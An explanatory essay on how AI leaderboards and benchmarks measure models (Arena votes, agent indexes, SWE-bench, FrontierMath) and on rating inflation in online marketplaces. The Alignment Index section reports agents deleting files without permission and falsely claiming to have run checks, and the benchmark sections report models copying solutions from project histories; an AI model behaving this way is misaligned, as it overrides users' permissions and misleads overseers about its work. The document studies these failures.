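A voter may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. Arena corrects for this by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ(xA − xB)))

Here x measures a feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates γ together with the models' strengths. If long answers add an average of 20 rating points to a model's score, and it would have scored 1,500 without the correction, it scores about 1,480 with it.

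The correction removes the average effect of length without distinguishing useful detail from padding, so a model that writes more because it explains more loses some deserved credit. Features that Arena doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone, still count in a model's favour. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in web search than in ordinary chat, and it stopped correcting the search leaderboard by default while it investigated.

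It is unclear how much style alone can raise a model's rank. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which gave long, heavily formatted answers, ranked 30 places above the downloadable version, but the two may have differed in more than style. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site rather than general ability.

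Arena has found other biases through its own experiments. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias before it counted these votes on the leaderboard in May. The bias towards the same company could have helped labs whose models were already popular on the site, whether or not their answers were better.

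### Do experts and fact checks agree with the votes?

Chiang and colleagues checked early Arena votes against expert opinion. They had experts compare answers from 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they looked up facts before deciding. The experts agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time, not far below the 79% to 90% agreement between two experts.

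This is good evidence that early voters weren't choosing at random. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than Llama-2-13B, so that comparison was fairly easy. Experts might agree less often with voters, and with one another, when comparing two of today's leading models.

In July 2026 Arena compared answers on factual accuracy. It sampled about 170,000 battles from its text and search arenas and extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from the answers. AI agents with web search estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the answer with the higher average probability won the comparison. About 87% of the claims in the text arena were true.

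A model's popularity with voters had only a weak positive correlation with its accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. GPT and Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

A high rating is weak evidence that a model's claims are true, because voters can't be expected to spot a mistake about something they don't know. But the weak correlation doesn't mean that voters usually preferred false answers. A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, which doesn't help anyone. Averaging also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a dangerous one, and the AI fact-checkers make errors.

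Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, and it published the results even though they lowered the scores of several large labs. However, users have to switch this ranking on. Arena presumably kept the old default because its scores have always been based on human preference, but this also spares those labs lower scores in the default ranking.

### The case for votes

One advantage of voting over other methods is that the person who wrote a request usually knows what would make the answer useful. Visitors also bring tasks they need help with, and Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million users a month. AI judges are cheaper, but they favor their own answers, choosing them 70% more often than humans do, according to Arena's research summaries (2026).

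The votes also put models from different years in a sensible order. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1,288 points in the autumn table, 238 behind the leader. With that gap, the leader should win about 80% of votes between them. Much older and smaller models, such as the original LLaMA 13B, are near the bottom of the November leaderboard.

Votes on everyday chat can miss large improvements in harder work. The table compares five models on the text leaderboard and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which scores them on longer coding tasks. Both sets of scores date from 22 November.

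| Model | Text score | Text rank | Coding score | Coding rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | 1 | 1,291 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | 3 | 1,327 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 5 | 1,315 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | 8 | 1,487 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | 9 | 1,263 | 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same text score, but 5.2 is 224 points ahead on coding. Both results could be right, because if most everyday questions are easy for both models, voters have little reason to prefer 5.2. In that case, the text score would mislead only someone who used it to choose a coding model.

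### Harder questions

Counting only the votes on difficult requests can make them more informative. In November 2025 Arena introduced an Expert leaderboard, which uses the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and reasoning. It also created eight leaderboards for occupations such as law, medicine and software. Arena says the expert prompts separate models more sharply.

A smaller set of prompts also means fewer votes. With 5.5% of the votes, the margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide, so the gaps between models have to be about 4.3 times as large to be equally clear. This can cancel out the benefit of using fewer prompts. In one of Arena's narrower text categories, first and tenth place are 59 points apart, about twice the gap on the full leaderboard. But the leader has only 605 votes in this category, and its margin of error is 25 points instead of 10, so it could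 still rank anywhere from first to third.

Even a category with many votes may not have enough to show which model is best. The software and IT leaderboard of 22 November 2026 had a third of all text votes, yet only one point separated the top two models. Confirming a gap that small would take about 464,000 votes directly comparing the two. A buyer choosing between them for software work would learn more from their prices than from their ranks.

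### Measuring agents at work

Arena's larger change in 2026 was to measure what models do as well as how people vote. In its Agent Mode, a model can run commands, search the web and edit files to complete a task. The leaderboard opened in June with five signals, listed in the methodology Arena published for it:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user praises the work more than they complain about it
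- whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, so differences in results shouldn't come from some models getting easier tasks. For each signal, it compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If users approved 62% of one model's tasks and the overall average was 55%, that model's effect would be 7 percentage points. Arena then averages each model's effects across signals and calculates 95% confidence intervals.

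Random assignment doesn't ensure that a signal measures the right thing, and Arena has already had to repair two of its signals. The correction signal originally counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%. Yet each left one mistake unfixed, and the second needed far fewer corrections. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so models now get credit for being right the first time.

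The command signal had the same fault, since it left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also counted some successful tests as failures. In October, Arena replaced it with a measure of failures per command, judged by an AI model, and reported that many models' scores had shifted. Before the repairs, these signals could rank models clearly but in the wrong order. Fixing them took Arena work and changed its customers' scores, so the repairs are evidence against the idea that Arena prefers faulty measurements.

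By 22 November the Coding Index covered more than a million sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of second place, and the top 15 models spanned 258 points, compared with 34 on the text leaderboard. The wider range does not necessarily mean better separation, because the two scales may not be equivalent. A wide range is also useful only if the margins of error are small by comparison, and the index's main table lists each model's score, cost and time but not its margin of error.

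Fable 5.2's overall lead also depends on how Arena combines the signals. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346 points, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,334. If the index is an average of its signals, Fable's large lead must come from the other three, which are praise, response to corrections and reliable use of commands. A buyer who cares mainly about finished tasks might consider the three models nearly equal. Fable's median cost per task was about four times that of the other two.

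In July, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models provisional ratings before enough human votes arrive (Arena, 2026). The accuracy of these early ratings depends on how well an automatic method predicts people's preferences.

### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index of October 2026 measures serious misconduct by agents, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks they never ran. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real use. It reported that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers and that newer generations generally did better.

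The index could reveal differences that votes miss, because a user may approve a finished task without noticing that the agent lied about testing it. How small a difference it can detect depends on how common the failures are. If the sessions were divided equally, each model would have about 3,300, enough to distinguish a model that misbehaves in 1% of sessions from one that does so in 1.6%, but not from one that does so in 1.3%. The index should therefore be better at identifying unusually unreliable models than at ranking the best ones.

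Outsiders will find Arena's agent scores harder to check than its vote-based rankings, for which it publishes code and a sample of the data. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, so anyone can study how scores changed. It has also promised to publish past agent scores recalculated under its new definitions. The recalculated scores would let researchers check how much each revision changed the order of the models, but not whether Arena labelled the underlying sessions correctly.

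To check the labels, an outsider would need to see what the user asked, what the agent did and how the judge decided. Agent sessions can contain private documents and company code, so Arena has a good reason not to publish them all. It could instead let an independent team label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often the team agreed with its judge.

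## Why do fixed benchmarks stop separating models, and who gains?

Fixed benchmarks avoid some of the problems of arenas. Every model answers the same questions, and a program can usually mark the answers, so scores don't depend on what voters like. But the questions stay the same while models improve and labs learn what to expect. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and very high saturation in 14 of those 29.

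### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues drew their candidate benchmarks from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that major labs published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from the reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample mostly shows what happens to popular benchmarks.

| Property | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of tests up to two years old are saturated, and 54.5% of those over five years old | The trend is not statistically significant on its own |
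| Number of questions | Larger tests are less saturated | The index formula already includes the number of questions |
| Private questions | No measurable difference | Only 4 tests are private, against 56 public ones |
| Expert authors | Less saturation than in crowdsourced tests | Crowdsourced tests are older |
| Several languages | Less saturation than in English-only tests | Multilingual tests average 33 months old, English-only ones 49 |
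| Known quality problems | More saturation | Tests with known problems average 52 months old, the others 31 |
| Open-ended answers | No measurable difference from multiple choice | Few; the two groups are of similar age |

Age and size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the properties together. Age doesn't explain much by itself, because an older test has had more time to leak into training data and models have had more time to get better at the task.

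The finding about size follows partly from the index's formula. If the best model scores 92% on a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the default index is 0.91 (very high) with 100 questions but 0.41 (moderate) with 10,000. Larger tests do measure a gap more precisely, so the formula reflects a real advantage, but the finding doesn't show that larger tests take longer to stop separating models.

The finding about private tests is the weakest because it rests on only four tests. If two of them were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but their data can't show that secrecy doesn't help.

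The case for expert-made tests is somewhat better, because they were less saturated than other tests of similar age. Several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after years of use, but the researchers warn that age may explain part of the difference.

### Half the tests or one in fourteen

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the September 2026 study of 56 benchmarks, excluded only four as saturated. That is 7%, compared with 48% in the study by Akhtar and colleagues.

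Both figures can be right because the studies compared different models. Akhtar and colleagues compared the best model with the fifth-best. The later study compared the best of 53 models with the median, and excluded a test only if the gap was less than 5% of the possible range. Its open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the median model was much weaker than the leaders. The tests also differed, since 39 of the 56 measured safety.

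Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions, the fifth-best scores 94% and the median scores 80%. The test would still separate strong models from weak ones, but not the leaders from one another. The later study would keep the test because the best model is 15 points above the median. The index of Akhtar and colleagues would be 0.97, and the top five would also be tied when judged by the ordinary standard error.

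A test can also separate models without measuring the skill it is named for. In the 56-benchmark study, tests of knowledge ranked models in much the same order as tests of reasoning. A buyer who has seen a high score on one may therefore learn little more from a high score on the other.

### Two coding tests that wore out

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems in open-source Python software, and a program then runs hidden tests on the changed code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create in 2024.

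The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve reliably, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a hidden test that rejected correct solutions because they lacked a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. A model could score higher by remembering the original software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned the later software version that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.

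OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced the official fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen part of the test in training, but not how many points each gained from it. If some gained more than others, the benchmark could rank them in the wrong order.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The top model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so by that estimate it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder reports that the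 evaluator Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### A mathematics test that models mastered

FrontierMath Tier 4 comes closer to a test that models simply outgrew. Its problems are research-level, and some would take a specialist several days. AI World reports that in early results, after the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

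Part of this rise may come from better marking. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a revised version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting or removing 42% of all the problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If the errors in all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4.

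Faulty questions can make a test look unsolved when models have nearly mastered it. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI estimated that even repeated attempts by all the models it had tested would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that apparent limit.

Tier 4 was also too small to separate close rivals. With 41 problems, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 22 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The test could detect a large advance in mathematics, but it could never have ranked the leading labs precisely.

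### What a tied index can hide

Some evaluators combine many tests into one score, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so that faults in any one test affect it less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A firm that chose a coding model by the overall index would have picked Astra, even though it did worse on coding tests.

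Epoch also gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand to the standards it expects of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two models were also close on the index.

The next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly level at the top of the index. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Astra had stayed at 65% on the hand-graded tasks while Fable scored 17 points higher. Neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

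Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks and real work can diverge partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark and labs sometimes train models for the test. The 17-point gap comes from one employer's work, so a hospital or a law firm might find a different gap, or none. The gap still shows that a tie on the index is weak evidence that two models are equally useful.

### Who keeps citing worn-out tests?

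A lab with the fifth-best model benefits from citing a saturated test, because it can truthfully say that its model scores about as well as the best one. The lab with the best model would prefer a test that still shows its lead.

A lab can benefit just as much from a test that measures the wrong thing. The 56-benchmark study reports that BBQ-accuracy is often the only test of social bias in recent commercial releases. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. The benchmark's rankings correlate more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, so a lab can improve its bias score by building a model that reasons better.

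This doesn't show that labs prefer saturated benchmarks in general. Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how saturated a benchmark was and how often it appeared in labs' reports. Those counts cover almost four years and include reports from before the benchmarks became saturated, so they can't show whether labs drop a benchmark promptly once it stops separating models.

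Old tests also survive because people know them and can use them to compare new models with earlier ones. Researchers still study MMLU, a test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models and found 63 wrong answers in the key. Errors in only 1.2% of the questions are enough to change the order of models whose scores are within a point of each other.

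*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking and listed misaligned incentives and commercial competition among the field's systemic problems. The review shows that researchers often raise these concerns, but it doesn't measure how often commercial interests change which tests people use.

### Who decides when a test is finished?

No one has the authority to retire a public benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but other labs could continue. Epoch AI still publishes scores for the test but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Readers can see old results there with a warning, but people can easily quote a score without mentioning it.

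Labs have an interest in which tests stay in use. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro coincided with the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI might have welcomed a reason to discredit a test made by Scale, which its rival Meta partly owns. But the faults in SWE-Bench Pro were real. OpenAI had already abandoned its own test on similar grounds, it published its method, and Artificial Analysis had reached the same decision earlier.

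A host can also affect whether a test looks saturated by choosing the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the host's standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it works, and 99.9% with another that preserves its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize published both scores. Readers who saw only the higher one would conclude that the test was saturated, although the lower one leaves plenty of room for improvement.

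### What a host loses or gains by replacing a test

A host that replaces a test has to pay for new questions and retest older models, or lose the comparison with them. Even routine maintenance can make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified on 12 February 2026 and retested the main models. Their scores rose so much that Epoch's default chart now omits the earlier results. Eleven days after the upgrade, OpenAI explained publicly why it had abandoned the benchmark.

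Keeping a saturated test costs less than building a new one, but it gives visitors little reason to return, since another score of 98% is hardly news. A new test can attract attention and funding. Epoch AI has already introduced two successors to FrontierMath's original tiers. One is a set of unsolved problems, and Epoch's *FrontierMath* page says a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported it. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the other, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026.

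An organisation that builds tests on commission may earn more when its old tests stop separating models, because customers then need new ones. OpenAI paid Epoch for FrontierMath's first 300 problems and later commissioned harder ones. The prospect of new commissions could tempt a builder to make tests that soon stop separating models, although nothing suggests that Epoch did so. That prospect gives the builder no reason to keep such a test in use.

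Hugging Face closed its popular Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open models on a small set of tests, in March 2025 because the tests were becoming obsolete. The 56-benchmark study cites data from the leaderboard's second version, covering 4,576 models and six tests. Hugging Face lost a well-known ranking that had brought developers to its site, but it also ended the expense of testing thousands of models, so the closure was not necessarily against its financial interests.

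### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became controversial because few people knew about it. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose the funding until then. Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

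According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and answers, except the answers to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any lab's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly. The contract didn't prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more systematically. It promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the start in future.

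Besiroglu had presented the 50 withheld answers as a way to check models independently, but Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the clarification. The set therefore provided no independent check on the o3 score when OpenAI announced it.

Later results give a better idea of whether access helped. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the answers to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the lower-tier problems whose answers OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose answers OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never received. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* similarly reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that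 Epoch had kept back.

These comparisons show no clear benefit from access, but the one for the lower tiers has only 53 problems on one side, so it can't rule out a true advantage of 20 points. GPT-6 Astra's result on Tier 4 is stronger evidence. Epoch removed seven problems in the revision, so at least 13 of the 20 it had kept back should have remained. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it must have solved nearly all of them.

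OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath doesn't fit the theory that labs pay for tests that blur differences between models. In 2024 o3 beat its rivals on FrontierMath by more than 20 points, which was useful publicity for OpenAI. The risk was that the test would favour OpenAI by giving it practice material that its competitors couldn't get. Saturating a benchmark can also bring publicity, but really only to the first lab to do it. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space described it as "completely saturating" FrontierMath's hardest tier.

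### Did models simply improve?

The simplest explanation for saturation is that models improved and a fixed test can't record anything above a perfect score. Researchers can test this explanation by giving models new questions. If high scores came mainly from having seen the old questions, models should do much worse on new ones.

There is good evidence that FrontierMath stopped separating models because they had become much better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the problems Epoch had kept back. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) also gave five AI systems ten research problems, and 30 experts marked the anonymous solutions. Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that runs Astra many times on each problem, solved nine.

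SWE-bench Verified stopped separating models partly because the models improved. But some models had also seen the answers, and faulty marking kept scores from rising further. Both faults can arise without anyone profiting from them. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which labs also use for training. The programmers who wrote the original tests wanted to check one particular change to their software, so they had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution.

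If hosts kept tests that no longer separate models for financial reasons, hosts that depended more on labs' money should retire them later. The cases here don't show this pattern. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated even though OpenAI had funded it, and Artificial Analysis, which sells some private tests to labs, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. But a few prominent cases can't settle the matter, because hosts that quietly keep old tests don't announce it. To test the theory, researchers would have to record who funded each benchmark, when the top models tied on it, and how long the host waited before revising it.

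### Remedies and their costs

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. The evidence supports several repairs, though most make a test more expensive or less useful in some other way.

Adding questions makes small gaps between models easier to detect but, as with arena votes, halving the smallest detectable gap takes four times as many questions. That is affordable for school-level arithmetic but very expensive for problems that only a few specialists can write. Extra questions also don't help if the best models can answer all of them.

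New questions prevent models from relying on old answers, and they can reveal differences that other tests understate. The only system in First Proof built on an open-weight model solved none of the ten problems, and the organisers concluded that such models trailed the leaders by much more than general benchmarks suggested. But marking 50 solutions took 30 experts two days, and ten problems were still too few to show whether a system that solved nine was really better than one that solved seven.

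FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved problems, so the answers can't be in the training data. It states each problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so it doesn't need a panel of experts to mark the results. But the benchmark can't separate models until one of them solves a problem, and once a solution becomes public, that problem is no longer a fair test for later models.

A host that keeps some answers secret can check whether access to the other answers raised a lab's score, as Epoch did. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so outsiders had little chance of noticing that so many of the unpublished ones needed correction.

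Audits find such errors, and AI has made audits cheaper. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. AI can shorten the list that people need to check, but in this case the AI-assisted review identified fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. Epoch has begun auditing other organisations' tests as well, through a programme called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

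Grading by hand costs more per task than automatic testing, and graders may disagree. But it is probably worth the expense for a company about to spend heavily on one of two models that seem equal. The company can use tasks from its own work, which Epoch's may not resemble.

The easiest fix is to publish the margin of error and decide in advance when a test will end. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set rules for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark once its leaders can no longer be told apart. A rule based on their index would depend heavily on how the index adjusts for the number of questions, so comparing the leading models question by question would be safer. A host could promise to revise a test if its top five models stayed tied for six months. The host would lose some discretion over a well-known product, but users would know that the test's survival didn't depend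 on which lab was ahead.

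## Why do marketplace and review-site ratings bunch near the top?

Online seller ratings are much older than chatbot rankings, and on many sites nearly every seller now scores close to the maximum. As with benchmarks, one explanation is that the sellers improved. But human raters can also lower their standards, and a site that earns a commission on every sale may not want to prevent that.

### A decade of rising stars

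*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in all five online marketplaces it studied. It uses detailed records from one, a site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Employers there rate each worker from one to five stars on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the site combines these into a single score.

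The 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation* reports that the average score rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that rise came in 2007. The share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. The other four marketplaces were a rival labour site, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable asset and a site for local services. All five prevent users from rating in revenge, for instance by hiding each side's rating until both have submitted theirs.

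Ratings might rise because workers gain experience, bad workers leave or the site gets better at matching people with jobs. Reputation inflation is a rise in ratings that no rise in satisfaction explains. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues needed another measure of how satisfied employers were, and they used the comments that employers write alongside their stars. The method has three steps:

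1. Train a program on comments from an early period to predict the number of stars from the words.
2. Apply the program to later comments, to estimate how many stars employers would once have given with the same words.
3. Count the rise in predicted stars as greater satisfaction and the rest of the rise as inflation.

Between the start of 2006 and the start of 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. By this method, greater satisfaction explains about 0.3 stars of the rise and inflation about 0.6. The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* and the 2017 paper *Reputation in the Long-Run* show that the estimate changes with the method.

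| Basis of the estimate | Share of the rise that is inflation |
|---|---|
| Program trained on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter | 67.7% |
| Program trained on 10,555 comments from a later period | 56.6% |
| 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 | 52.3% |
| Estimate in the 2017 paper | 35–45% |

These figures could be too low, because written praise can also be inflated. One employer, for example, called a piece of code the most impressive in the history of software development. The figures could also be too high, because a program trained on a small set of old comments may miss newer ways of expressing delight.

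Comparing identical sentences avoids the second problem. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. But this comparison misses the rapid rise of 2007, and the average rating rose by only 0.21 stars over the years the comparison covers. Inflation probably caused about half of the rise or more, but the exact share is uncertain. The abstract of the 2022 article says only that inflation caused "much of" the rise.

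INFORMS's press release *Five-Star Rating?* (2022) quotes Filippas as saying about the rise in ratings that "it's not because people are more satisfied". His claim is stronger than the estimates support, since they attribute between about 32% and 65% of the rise to greater satisfaction.

### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the labour site began asking employers privately whether they would hire the same worker again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the worker at least four stars. Almost nobody praised a worker in private and criticised them in public.

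In June 2014, the site replaced the private question with a 0-to-10 scale. Over the next nine months, private scores fell, while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

In March 2015 the site began to show each worker's average private score on their profile, updating it only after five new scores so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Fear of an angry worker is therefore unlikely to be the only reason employers were generous in public, since they also became more generous when workers couldn't trace their scores. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to damage a worker's prospects.

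The change applied to everyone at the same time, so there was no control group. The conclusion depends on the written comments remaining a fair measure of satisfaction after the change. The effect was also small at first. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between scores and comments widened immediately by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale, then by 0.011 points a month.

In the 2019 version, Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this rate the average would reach the maximum in about seven years, leaving very little information in the scores. That assumes a steady rise, but they note that growth might slow near the top, as it had for the public ratings.

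### How a good rating becomes a bad one

Reluctance to harm a worker explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues suggest that generous ratings change what each number of stars means:

1. An employer receives mediocre work that deserves three stars. A low rating could cost the worker future jobs, so the employer gives four.
2. Other employers do the same, and the average rises.
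3. People who are hiring compare each worker with the average. Four stars was better than usual when the average was 3.74, but it looks like a warning when the average is 4.85.
4. Four stars now harms a worker as much as three stars once did, so a reluctant employer gives five.
5. Most workers end up with five stars. The scale goes no higher, so excellent workers can't stand out from adequate ones.

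The researchers also built a mathematical model with two kinds of worker and two ratings, good and bad. An employer who receives bad work gets some satisfaction, b, from rating it honestly. A bad rating lowers the worker's future pay by an amount Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, through guilt or the worker's complaints. The employer gives a false good rating when b ≤ c × Δw.

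In one example, half of the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. The table shows how much the ratings reveal as honesty declines. A pay of 1 equals what a successful job is worth to the employer.

| Dissatisfied employers who rate honestly | Jobs that receive a bad rating | Chance that a worker with a good rating is the better kind | Pay lost after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
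| All | 50% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Half | 25% | 60% | 0.24 |
| One in five | 10% | 53% | 0.20 |

When only one dissatisfied employer in five is honest, a worker with a good rating is only slightly more likely to be the better kind than a worker chosen at random, whose chance is 50%. A worker with a bad rating still has an 80% chance of being the worse kind, as in every other row, but few workers receive one.

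The last column doesn't fit the five-step explanation. In the model, a bad rating hurts a worker less as false praise becomes more common, because a good rating is worth less. This helps explain why inflation slows and eventually stops. But the model has only two ratings, so there is no middling rating that could come to look bad. The evidence that employers are reluctant to harm workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that each round of generous ratings leads to the next.

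If raters inflate scores because they are reluctant to harm someone, scores should be less inflated where a bad rating hurts nobody. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of films and other products tend to be lower on average and more spread out. They also cite a study of a travel site in which Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found that fewer guests left bad reviews after hotels began replying to reviews, even though the hotels had not improved. Replies may remind guests that a person will read what they write.

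### Airbnb and TripAdvisor

In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers compared Airbnb, where guests and hosts rate each other, with TripAdvisor, where only guests give ratings. Both sites rounded a property's average to the nearest half star. The table shows the 2015 figures.

| Type of property | Average rating | Share with 4.5 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, all properties | 4.7 | 94% |
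| TripAdvisor, holiday rentals | 4.6 | 84% |
| TripAdvisor, bed and breakfasts | 4.2 | 56% |
| TripAdvisor, hotels | 3.8 | 26% |

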